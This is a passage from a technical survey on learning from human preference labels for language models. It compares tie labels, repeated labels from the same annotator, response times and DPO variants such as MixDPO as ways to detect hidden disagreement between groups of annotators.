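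The Rao-Kupper model also conflicts with the assumption that people who would call a tie pick either response with equal probability when forced to choose. In the model, these people still perceive a small difference and choose based on it. At a reward gap of 2, they choose the better response about 69% of the time. This doesn't change the result for population B, because its two halves favour opposite responses and their forced choices still split evenly.

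A tie option removes the problem by letting undecided people say so. The difference between the shares of wins then gives μ directly, with no assumption about how people behave when forced to pick a winner. This is an advantage over pairwise labels even for a developer who isn't interested in hidden groups.

### The simulation

Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory by simulating 360 comparisons in three equal groups. In the first group, τ and n were both 0.02, so the right response was to average out the noise. In the second, τ was 0.35 and n was 0.02, so the right response was to personalise. In the third, τ was 0.02 and n was 0.35, so the right response was to ask more. All three groups had the same set of values for μ, so pairwise labels could not distinguish them.

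Each comparison received 512 pairwise labels. The researchers then added between 2 and 64 tie labels, the same number of repeated pairs of labels, or both, and classified each comparison by whether its estimated τ and n exceeded 0.15. They repeated the simulation 250 times.

The results matched the theorem. Tie labels identified the comparisons with many non-binary answers but did not separate noise from persistent disagreement, while repeated labels identified persistent disagreement but did not separate noise from non-binary answers. Only the two together reliably separated all three groups. The rule for pairwise labels alone always resulted in averaging out the noise, which by design was right for exactly a third of the comparisons.

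This confirms the algebra but doesn't show that the method is useful on real data. The researchers generated the labels from their own model, which assumes that undecided people choose either option with equal probability and that a person's repeated answers are independent given their type. They did not fit a reward model or train a language model. The three groups were also well separated, and each comparison had 512 labels, far more than in a typical preference dataset.

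The paper's formal guarantee requires even more labels. To classify all 360 comparisons correctly with 95% probability, its formulas require about 1,300 tie labels, 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 pairwise labels for each comparison. These are worst-case figures, and the simulation did well with far fewer labels. Tie labels are still the smallest requirement, because the developer can count non-binary answers directly, while an estimate of τ combines two noisy averages.

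### Recording a split vote as a tie

A developer who collects several labels on each pair of responses might store an even split as a tie. But a tie label means that one person preferred neither response, while in an even split everyone may have had a preference. In the terms of Saravanan and colleagues, the developer would record that n is 1 when τ may be 1 instead. If so, a developer who followed their advice would ask for more information about a question on which people had already made up their minds.

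Ties that the developer creates from votes also lose the information that makes real tie labels useful. If four people vote on a pair, populations A and B both split 2–2 about 37.5% of the time, because the votes are still pairwise labels. When individuals label ties themselves, the tie rates of A and B differ by 25 percentage points. Vote splits also arise from random error alone, which makes a population that agrees on a reward gap of 1 split 2–2 about 23% of the time.

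Training on such records pulls the reward margin to zero on questions where both groups care. A tie in DPO-RK has a stronger pull than a pairwise label with a randomly chosen winner has in plain DPO. Chen and colleagues did not test split votes, so this danger is an inference from their loss function.

Recording a split vote as a tie may do little harm if one model serves everyone. Plain DPO trained on the individual votes also settles at a margin of 0 when they split evenly, and for population B this is the best compromise by average reward. A tie label is a worse compromise when the vote is only roughly even, because a 60–40 split implies a margin of 0.41, which the label would erase.

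Storing split votes as ties does much more damage if the developer wants a model for each group. The stored tie no longer shows who voted for which response, so EM-DPO can't use it to sort annotators. Adding the tie to every voter's record wouldn't help, because two models with margins of +2 and −2 give a tie the same probability, whichever group the voter belongs to. Training on the tie would also pull both margins towards 0. If all the labels on formality were ties made from split votes, neither model would learn its group's preference.

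Selective Tie Learning, which trains on the ties with the largest margins, could make this worse. If the model has learned one group's taste from other labels, ties that come from split votes on that taste will have large margins, and the method will train on them. A developer can avoid the problem by storing each vote separately, with a random identifier for the voter, and using the tie label only when a voter chose it.

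## What do people mean when they call a tie?

A person who calls a tie may see no difference between two responses, find them equally good in different ways, be unable to compare them, or not want to decide. The tie models added to DPO assume that the person finds the responses about equally good. Experiments suggest that people also call ties when they are torn or think the difference is too small to act on.

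### Four reasons for a tie

| What the tie records | Example | Do the tie models describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| No perceived difference | Two close paraphrases | Yes |
| Equal value despite clear differences | Two good poems in different styles | Yes |
| Inability to compare | A blunt, accurate answer and a kind, vague one | No |
| Unwillingness to decide | Two programs that the annotator hasn't tested | No |

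The paraphrases and the poems both have a reward gap near zero, so the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models treat them alike. Someone who can't weigh accuracy against kindness has no settled reward gap, and someone who hasn't tested the programs might strongly prefer one after testing them.

A small improvement to one answer can show whether an annotator finds two answers equally good or can't compare them. If someone finds two poems exactly equal, improving a line in one should break the tie. Someone torn between accuracy and kindness will probably stay torn after the developer corrects a typo in one answer. A single "neither" button records both cases the same way.

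### Coin flips over a kidney

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin", and did so 30% of the time.

| Group and treatment of coin flips | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
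| Had to choose | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips discarded | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, half a vote to each patient | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduces the forced choices. If the other votes had stayed the same, about 71% of the people who flipped a coin would have picked the more popular patient when they had to choose. A developer who splits ties evenly therefore wrongly assumes that these people were choosing at random.

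McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes flip a coin even when two options aren't equal. This is compatible with the Rao-Kupper model, in which people who call a tie still lean slightly towards one option. With one reward gap and one threshold, both chosen to match the 83% and the 30%, the model predicts 91% and 79% for the other two figures, which is fairly close.

McElfresh and colleagues report a finding that fits less easily. When two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four, people overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker if they have to choose, but most would flip a coin if they could. They evidently notice the difference and agree on which patient it favours, but may think it too small to decide who gets a kidney. If 90% chose the lighter drinker and half would flip a coin, the Rao-Kupper threshold would have to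 be about 2.2, twice the value that fits the 15 questions.

In a larger survey, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to each person's answers. Of the 106 people who flipped a coin at least once, 29 were best fitted by a model in which people are undecided when the difference is small, and 22 by one in which they are undecided when both patients seem deserving. A neural network, which doesn't show why people are undecided, fitted best for 30. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the classification of any one person is uncertain. Another 26 people never flipped a coin, which suggests that people differ greatly in how readily they use the option.

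Language models choose to flip a coin less often than people do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave several models the same kind of choice, and even the Claude 3.5 model that flipped a coin most often did so much less than human participants. The researchers also replaced the coin flip with more specific answers, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". Such answers would also help a developer interpret people's ties.

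### A person torn between priorities

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person who judges by several priorities at once. Each priority has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a pair of responses, A and B, the model adds up the weighted evidence for each separately. The person is indifferent if the combined evidence is below a threshold, and torn if the difference between the two sides is less than a set fraction of the combined evidence. Otherwise, they prefer the response with more evidence. The table sets both the threshold and the fraction at 0.25.

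| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Torn |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Prefers A |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | Indifferent |

The reward gap is 0.20 in both of the first two rows, but the person is torn in one and decided in the other. A model that uses only this gap would give both pairs the same chance of a tie.

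To check whether people experience this kind of conflict, Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Each participant talked through three choices between kidney patients. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on two or more. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." However, the interviewers expected all three choices to be difficult. In the first, they set two features that the participant had called relevant against each other. The interviews therefore show that people can be torn, but not how often this happens with ordinary questions.

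Flanigan and Si also prove that comparing responses one pair at a time can't reveal some priorities at all. These priorities concern the overall pattern of decisions, such as whether harm falls disproportionately on one group. For example, someone may want a chatbot to favour neither political party overall, but have no view on which party a particular answer should favour.

### How many questions does permitted indecision save?

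Flanigan and Si's results on learning come from simulated people. Each person had five priority weights, one for each known feature of the candidates. An algorithm chose the most informative questions and estimated the weights from the answers. They repeated this for 40 random sets of weights.

They first required undecided people to choose, while the algorithm assumed that everyone followed the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much utility the resulting decisions lost, as a percentage of the available range.

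| How undecided people chose | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| By tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| By their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| By picking the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Typical decisions were only slightly worse, but the estimated weights were off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. When people fell back on their most important priority, the algorithm overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of 40 runs.

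Flanigan and Si then let people report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With forced choices, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even when people followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided answers left an error of 0.34 after 100 questions. Separate buttons for "indifferent" and "torn" helped only slightly more than a single button for indecision.

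An undecided answer can be very informative because it means that the evidence on the two sides is either weak or nearly balanced, which may be true for only a narrow range of weights. But such answers are unusually reliable in the simulation, because the simulated people make errors when they state a preference but never about whether the total evidence is too weak for them to care. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might overuse the option to save effort, and that the benefit may be smaller if an algorithm doesn't choose the questions. The simulation also learns one person's weights from that person's own answers, so the benefit doesn't carry over to anonymous data from a mixed population.

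### Ties in votes on chatbots

Ties are common when people compare chatbots. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 160,000 votes from three Chatbot Arena datasets, and 30–40% of the votes in each dataset were ties. Under the Rao-Kupper model, ties are most frequent when two responses are equally good, so the tie rate for equally good responses must be at least as high as the overall rate. This requires a threshold of at least 0.62 for a 30% tie rate and at least 0.85 for a 40% tie rate, so TODO's threshold of 0.50 is too low for these votes.

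To find out when users call ties, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones, probably because both chatbots answer easy questions well and often give the same answer to objective ones. But ties were hardly more common between chatbots with similar overall ratings.

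Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie means two chatbots are equally capable. They tested four rating systems that normally move two chatbots' ratings closer together after a tie. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the system.

This isn't evidence against the tie models in DPO, because they concern the rewards of two particular responses. A strong chatbot and a weak one can give equally good answers to an easy question, and a tie is an accurate label for that pair. The mistake is to infer from that tie that the chatbots would do equally well on a hard question.

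### Disagreement when people can call a tie

Datasets with several annotators per pair show how often people disagree even when they could have called a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two of them. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators gave each response a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the scores.

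Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded pairs with high disagreement, so developers who used it would have missed many of these conflicts.

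The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and assigned one or more causes to each.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse at all | 5% | 4% |

One unclear request was for the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities, while the other displayed a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Three of the researchers classified 50 pairs from each dataset to check the categories, but they agreed only moderately on the causes, so the percentages are approximate.

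Reward models scored pairs that divided annotators more like clear preferences than like ties. One model, trained to predict the average HelpSteer2 scores, gave the two responses scores that differed on average by 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had significant preferences in opposite directions, and 0.86 when most called a tie. For the standard reward models, identifying divided pairs by looking for small differences in reward worked slightly worse than chance.

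Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts both the average reward of a response and how much it varies between people. They trained it on every annotator's answer, with ties, slight preferences and significant preferences as separate outcomes. Given one divided pair and one undivided pair, it ranked the divided one as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. It was as accurate as standard models at predicting preferences. The improvement is modest, but the model used information that developers lose when they store only the majority's choice.

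A language model judge also failed to flag the disputed pairs. On MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73% of the pairs where people agreed on one, 43% of those where most people called a tie, and 74% of those where people disagreed. Developers therefore can't rely on ties from such a judge to find the questions that divide people.

### Forced choice or a tie option?

Researchers argued over forced choice long before chatbots existed. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of perception, let participants give undecided answers and split those answers evenly between the options. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, note that researchers later turned against allowing undecided answers, and that a 2015 standard for judging compressed images requires people to choose.

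Jenadeleh and colleagues compared the two formats using a question with a correct answer. They showed 254 online workers pairs of images for five seconds and asked which contained more dots. One image had 300 dots, and the other had between 302 and 340. Everyone answered 40 questions with a "not sure" option and 40 without it.

People used the "not sure" option surprisingly little. When the images had 300 and 302 dots, they chose it only 14% of the time, and their other answers were right 52.5% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. This resembles the taste tests in which people state a preference between identical samples. Under the Rao-Kupper model, the 14% rate implies a threshold of about 0.28, far below the minimum for chatbot votes, so a developer can't apply a threshold from one task to another.

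The "not sure" option reduced the median rating of mental demand from 77.5 to 75 out of 100, but the overall workload score didn't change. Jenadeleh and colleagues report that when people had the option, their answers fitted a standard model of perception better and matched the true numbers of dots more closely. They also cite a hearing study in which people answered more consistently on retesting when they could say they were unsure.

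Still, the forced answers contained some extra information. Across all 20 levels of difficulty, they were right 71.7% of the time, compared with 70.3% for the format that allowed "not sure", counting each "not sure" as half right. If the option changed nothing else, people who said "not sure" would have been right about 65% of the time when forced to choose. That is only about two standard errors above chance, but the 71% figure from the kidney questions supports the same conclusion. Forced choice can therefore reveal weak preferences, and it stops people from avoiding hard questions.

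Ties are informative, so a tie option doesn't necessarily waste that information. Under the Rao-Kupper model with a known threshold of 1.10, a label collected with a tie option contains about 12% more information about the reward gap than a forced choice when the responses are equally good, and about twice as much at a gap of 2. The advantage for equally good responses disappears if people call them a tie more than about 62% of the time. If the developer discards the ties, the remaining labels at a gap of 2 together contain about 40% less information than forced choices on all the pairs would have. A tie option is most useful to a developer who plans to train on the ties and can estimate how readily people call them.

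A developer could also ask people to choose first and then ask whether they think the difference matters. In the kidney example, this would record both that people favour the lighter drinker and that most would rather flip a coin.

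## Can repeated labels from the same person replace richer formats?

Two pairwise labels from each person can reveal hidden disagreement that one label per person can't. This is the main objection to the claim that DPO needs three-way choices, because a developer who pays annotators usually knows who gave which label. But learning what a particular person wants takes many more than two labels, unless the developer assumes that people's preferences have something in common.

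Chidambaram and colleagues prove their negative result for people who each give a single pairwise label, which they describe as close to real-world practice. But in their survey simulation, each person gave 32 linked labels. Real linked data also exist. PRISM, one of the datasets *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses, has more than 1,500 annotators, with demographic details and profiles of their values.

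### Asking the same question twice

Suppose a person has a fixed chance p of choosing response A over response B. If they judge the pair twice, their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Two different people disagree with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the population average of p. Saravanan and colleagues show that

(disagreement between people) − (disagreement within a person) = τ / 2,

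where τ is persistent disagreement, the variance across people in how far they lean towards A or B. The table applies this to a pair of responses that differ by 1 unit of formality.

| Weights on formality | Two people disagree | One person gives two different answers | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 (population A) | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Half +2, half −2 (population B) | 50% | 21% | 0.58 |
| 40% +2, 60% 0 | 45% | 38% | 0.14 |
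| 70% +2, 30% −2 | 45% | 21% | 0.49 |

Members of population B disagree with each other half the time but contradict themselves only 21% of the time. The 29-point difference is half of 0.58. The 0.45 given earlier for B came from labels with a tie option, which turns some weak leanings into ties. Repeated labels also separate the last two populations, which anonymous pairwise labels can't.

If about 12 people answered twice, B's rate of self-contradiction would be two standard errors below 50%. Estimates of τ are too low on average, because the calculation subtracts the square of the estimated average lean, and random error tends to make that square too large. With only 10 anonymous labels for the average lean, the estimates of τ for population B would average 0.48 instead of 0.58. Saravanan and colleagues give a correction for this.

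As in the simulation by Saravanan and colleagues, repeated labels from the same person can't on their own distinguish noise from a lack of preference, so a tie option would still help.

### Two linked labels are enough in the linear model

Chidambaram and colleagues consider people who give one pairwise label and people who give a great many, but not people who give two. In the linear model, two are enough to identify the distribution of weights. With a single feature, let d again be the difference between the two responses and θ a person's weight. The chance that a person gives the same answer twice, averaged over the population, is

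P(same answer) = 1/2 + (d²/8) × avg(θ²) − (d⁴/48) × avg(θ⁴) + …

These are the even moments, which are missing from anonymous pairwise labels. All of them remain in the series, and the odd moments come from the shares of people who choose each response. Two linked labels per person therefore identify the whole distribution if the weights have an upper limit and the pairs people see are unrelated to their weights. As with three-way choices, the argument extends to several features.

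The word "necessity" in the title of Chidambaram and colleagues' paper is therefore too strong for developers who have annotator identifiers, but the paper's negative result still holds without identifiers.

### When people remember their first answer

The identity assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given their type, but someone who remembers the first answer may repeat it. If 58% of population A did so and the rest chose at random again, people would contradict themselves 21% of the time, the same rate as in population B, so a developer would conclude that an indifferent population was deeply divided. Memory would also exaggerate real disagreement. If 30% of population B repeated their first answer, the estimate of τ would rise from 0.58 to 0.71.

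A developer could wait several weeks before repeating the question, or hide the repeat among many other pairs. Waiting also helps distinguish temporary moods from lasting tastes. Someone who is impatient one afternoon may prefer short answers for that whole session, and if both labels came from it, the preference would look lasting.

Asking each person about two different pairs avoids the problem of memory. Suppose each pair differs by 1 unit of formality. Members of population B choose the more formal response in both pairs or in neither 79% of the time, compared with 50% for population A. But the test works only if the same taste applies to both pairs. If people's taste for formality in letters were unrelated to their taste for formality in recipes, their choices on a letter pair and a recipe pair would match 50% of the time, even in a population divided over both.

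### Correcting DPO with two linked labels

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to correct the single model that DPO trains. They first train a separate model to predict the chance that one person chooses a given response in each of two pairs. The two pairs can be different in training, so people don't have to answer the same question twice. They then apply this model with the same pair in both positions, which relies on it generalising to a case that may not be in its training data.

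For a repeated pair, the chance of choosing A both times is the average of p² across people. Subtracting the square of the average of p gives the variance of people's choice probabilities. Shirali and colleagues convert this into the variance of their reward gaps:

variance of gaps ≈ (variance of p) / (slope of σ at the average gap)².

In population B, p is 88% for half the people and 12% for the other half, so its variance is 0.145. The average gap is 0, where the slope of the logistic curve is 1/4. Dividing the variance of p by the square of this slope gives an estimate of about 2.3, although the true variance of the gap is 4. The estimate is too low because the formula treats the curve as a straight line, on which a gap of 2 would move p by 50 percentage points instead of 38. The formula is accurate for small gaps, giving 0.24 instead of 0.25 for gaps of ±0.5, but its estimate is far too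 low for large ones, giving 3.7 instead of 16 for gaps of ±4.

The corrected method uses the variance to predict how often people choose A:

predicted share = σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × variance,

where m is the reward margin and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. At a margin of 0, σ″ is zero, so the correction leaves DPO's margin for population B unchanged. That margin already equals the average reward gap.

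The correction matters when the average gap isn't 0. If half the people have a gap of +2 and half have −1, the average is 0.5 but DPO learns a margin of 0.30. Starting from 0, the corrected loss would settle at about 0.51. This is partly luck. The correction is approximate and would give a margin of 0.63 with the true variance of 2.25, but the estimated variance is 1.7, which almost exactly offsets that error.

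Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in their small simulation with 40 responses in a circle. Plain DPO favoured the compromise in the middle, but the corrected version favoured the responses at −10 and 10, as does the model that maximises average reward. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought the results even closer to that model's, possibly because the formula underestimates the variance when gaps are large.

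### Learning only from unanimous pairs

Another loss from Shirali and colleagues recovers the average reward exactly but needs much more information. For every pair, the developer collects one label from each type of annotator. The method assumes the types are equally common and uses a pair only if all its labels agree.

The reason this works is clearest with two types, whose reward gaps are g₁ and g₂. The chance that both choose A, divided by the chance that both choose B, is

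σ(g₁)σ(g₂) / (σ(−g₁)σ(−g₂)) = exp(g₁ + g₂).

Among unanimous pairs, the log-odds of A therefore equal the sum of the gaps, which is twice the average gap. With K types, they are K times the average. The loss multiplies DPO's margin by K so that the margin itself ends up equal to the average. In the population with gaps of +2 and −1, both types choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time. The log-odds are 1, and half of that is the correct average of 0.5.

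The types disagree in the other 68% of cases, so the method discards those labels. In population B it would discard 79%. The waste grows quickly with the number of types. Ten indifferent types would all agree only about once in 500 attempts, so each usable pair would take about 5,000 labels.

Shirali and colleagues proved that this waste is unavoidable for a broad class of losses. With more than three types, any such loss that reliably yields the best model for average reward must ignore pairs on which the types disagree. The class covers losses that add up a term for each pair and depend on the two responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference models. A developer can avoid this limit by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and relabelling the dataset before running DPO. This uses all the labels but takes more training and storage.

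In the Llama-3-8B experiment with three simulated types, this loss raised DPO's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%, or 368 more correct test pairs.

The comparison doesn't account for the extra labels. When the three types disagreed on a pair, the researchers kept the pair and sampled new labels until all three agreed. Unanimous labels are also less noisy. If all three types preferred A by 1, a single label would favour A 73% of the time and a unanimous one 95%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cleaner labels rather than from handling disagreement correctly.

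The method can't replace a richer format when the groups are hidden, because it needs one annotator of each type for every pair, and a developer can't arrange that without already knowing the groups.

### How many pairs reveal what one person wants?

With enough labels from one person, a developer can learn that person's preferences without knowing about any groups. Lemma 4.3 of Chidambaram and colleagues gives the condition for this in the linear model. Each pair gives an equation in which the person's weights, multiplied by the feature differences and added up, equal the log-odds of their choice. If the pairs are varied enough, only one set of weights satisfies all the equations.

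Suppose someone compares two equally accurate responses and chooses the one that is 1 unit more formal 88% of the time. The log-odds are 2, so their weight on formality is 2. They also choose a response that is 1 unit more formal but 1 unit less accurate 73% of the time. The log-odds for this pair are 1, so their weight on accuracy is 2 − 1 = 1. A second pair that differed only in formality would have added no information about their weight on accuracy.

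Each person must judge at least as many varied pairs as the reward has features, so a reward with 1,000 features requires at least 1,000 pairs per person. In practice each person would need to give more labels than that, because the lemma assumes their exact choice probabilities are known. Even after 20 independent judgments of one pair, an estimate of 88% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that, for realistic reward models, the number of labels needed per person would grow essentially to infinity.

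This conclusion applies when each person's preferences are estimated separately. EM-DPO needs far fewer labels from each person because it assumes that everyone belongs to one of a few types, so a person's labels only have to show which type they belong to.

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) analyses a method in which users share features instead of types. The method learns a small set of features from all users' labels together, and each user's reward puts its own weights on those features. If ten features are enough, each person's labels only have to determine ten weights. Pairwise labels are sufficient, but the developer must know which user gave each one.

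Kang proves that the method works efficiently if and only if the users are diverse enough, meaning that their weights cover every feature direction that could change which response is best for someone. The total reward users lose through wrong recommendations then stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Otherwise, for every method in a broad class, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. The proofs assume a fixed set of users, each with a clear favourite among the possible responses.

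Diversity helps because people who don't care about formality provide no information about which responses are formal. In population B, both halves provide this information. Their opposite preferences would cancel out in anonymous pairwise labels, but they are useful here because the method fits separate weights for each user.

The evidence comes only from simulations. In one, five numbers described each prompt and five described each response, so fitting a user's reward separately would have required 25 weights. The shared features reduced this to ten. The lost reward levelled off as predicted, but the simulation ran for 400,000 comparisons with ten users, an average of 40,000 each. This result doesn't show that the method works with the few dozen labels an annotator might realistically give.

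Results with real preferences are mixed. Kang cites three studies from 2025. In two of them, methods of this kind beat a single model shared by everyone, but in the third, by Rezk and colleagues, the single model often did as well or better.

### Assuming a distribution of preference strength

MixDPO, the method of Imai and colleagues, uses ordinary pairwise labels and no annotator identifiers. It adds an assumption about how strongly people feel. In DPO, the constant β determines how sharply the predicted choice responds when the model makes one response more probable. MixDPO lets β vary. If Δ is the reward margin before multiplication by β, the loss is

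−log(average of σ(β × Δ) over the distribution of β).

Imai and colleagues assume that β follows either a log-normal or a gamma distribution, and they fit its parameters while training the language model.

Both distributions allow only positive values, so everyone must prefer the same response and can differ only in how reliably they choose it. MixDPO therefore can't represent population B. It can fit a 50–50 split only with a Δ of 0, which DPO also learns. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

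Ruling out opposite preferences removes the obstacle in Lemma 4.1, but labels on one pair still can't determine the distribution of preference strength. If A wins 80% of the time, every annotator may have a reward gap of 1.39, or half may have a gap of 3 and the other half a gap of 0.6. Comparisons among several responses to the same prompt could help distinguish these cases, but most datasets have few of them. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution and on how the network generalises.

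The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer after preference training to its answer before training, on 425 test prompts per dataset. Community Alignment contains judgments from people in different cultures.

| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
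| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Helpful and Harmless, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Helpful and Harmless, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The log-normal version did better than DPO in every comparison, but only the gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version produced the 11.2-point improvement that Imai and colleagues highlight, but it also lost 11 and 17 points on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They ran DPO only with a β of 0.1, whereas MixDPO could adjust the average β during training. Testing DPO with other β values would show whether the gains came from the variation in β.

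Imai and colleagues also suggest using the fitted variance of β to measure how much people in a dataset differ. This variance fell quickly on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which they treat as relatively uniform. But that dataset mixes labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, which can favour opposite responses, and a low variance in strength is not evidence against such conflict.

### Using response times

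People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. A developer could therefore time each choice without asking annotators for anything extra. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence for the two responses accumulates, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a limit and the person chooses. A larger reward gap makes the evidence build up faster. The choices still follow the Bradley-Terry model, and for a gap of g the average decision time is

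T₀ × tanh(g/2) / (g/2),

where T₀ is the average time for two equally good responses. At a gap of 2, people take 76% as long as they would if they were indifferent, and at a gap of 4 they take 48% as long.

Decision times are most useful when one response is clearly better, because choices are then so consistent that they reveal little about the size of the gap between the responses. For a single pair, the formulas of Sawarni and colleagues imply that at a gap of 2, choices alone require 1.8 times as many labels as choices with decision times, and at a gap of 4, about 7 times as many. Their loss uses an estimate of each pair's average decision time, but they designed it so that small errors in that estimate have little effect on the learned reward. It outperformed training on choices alone in tests on simulated and partly simulated data, including a task with images.

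Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same reward function, so they don't test whether decision times can reveal hidden groups. In principle they can because, like the chance of a tie, the average time depends on the size of a person's reward gap but not on its direction. Population B would take 76% as long as population A to decide on average, even though both split 50–50. With about 47 timed labels, that difference would be two standard errors.

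Response times have the same weakness as ties. A developer needs to know how much evidence people require before choosing, just as they need to know the threshold for calling a tie. If members of population A required less evidence, they could choose as fast as population B while still being indifferent.

Hidden groups also distort the rewards that this method learns. The method relies on the reward gap being proportional to the average choice (+1 for A, −1 for B) divided by the average decision time. In the population with gaps of +2 and −1, this ratio gives a gap of 0.36, which is slightly closer to the true average of 0.5 than DPO's 0.30. However, people with weaker preferences still count for too much because they take longer to choose.

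Reading time is another problem with chatbot responses. The formula covers only the time spent deciding, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need to take in the options can depend on the text. Annotators may spend a minute reading two long answers and a few seconds choosing between them, so small differences in reading speed could obscure differences in decision time.

### Comparing the options

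| Data or method | What it can identify | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairwise labels | How the population splits on each pair | Prompts are unrelated to people's types | Two responses to read |
| Same pair twice, linked | Persistent disagreement on that pair | People don't answer from memory | Identifiers and a second judgment |
| Two linked labels on varied pairs | The distribution of weights | Linear rewards with bounded weights | Identifiers and a second judgment |
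| Many linked labels per person | Each person's weights | Known features, at least as many varied pairs as features | Possibly thousands of labels per person |
| Linked labels with shared features | Each person's weights | A few shared features and diverse users | Fewer labels per person, but a more complex model |
| One label from every type | The average reward | Known types of equal size | Discards every pair that divides the types |
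| Three-way choices | The distribution of weights | Linear rewards, and a third response doesn't change the odds between the other two | About 50% more reading |
| Tie labels | The distribution of weights | Linear rewards with bounded weights, and a known threshold that everyone shares | One extra answer option |
| Response times | The size of preferences | Known caution and reading time | A timer |
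| MixDPO | Differences in strength | Nobody has opposite preferences | 2–10% more training time |

The formats also differ in how much people must read to reveal the division in population B. Under the models used here, the simple two-standard-error test takes about 16 comparisons with a tie option, which means reading 32 responses. Twelve people judging a pair twice would read 48, although the second reading might be quicker. About 20 three-way choices would involve 60 responses, and 47 timed comparisons would involve 94. These differences are small enough that reading time alone is unlikely to determine the best format. A developer would do better to choose the format whose assumption is easiest to check with their annotators. For example, they can check whether memory affects repeated labels just by comparing people who repeat a question after an hour with people who repeat it after a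 month.
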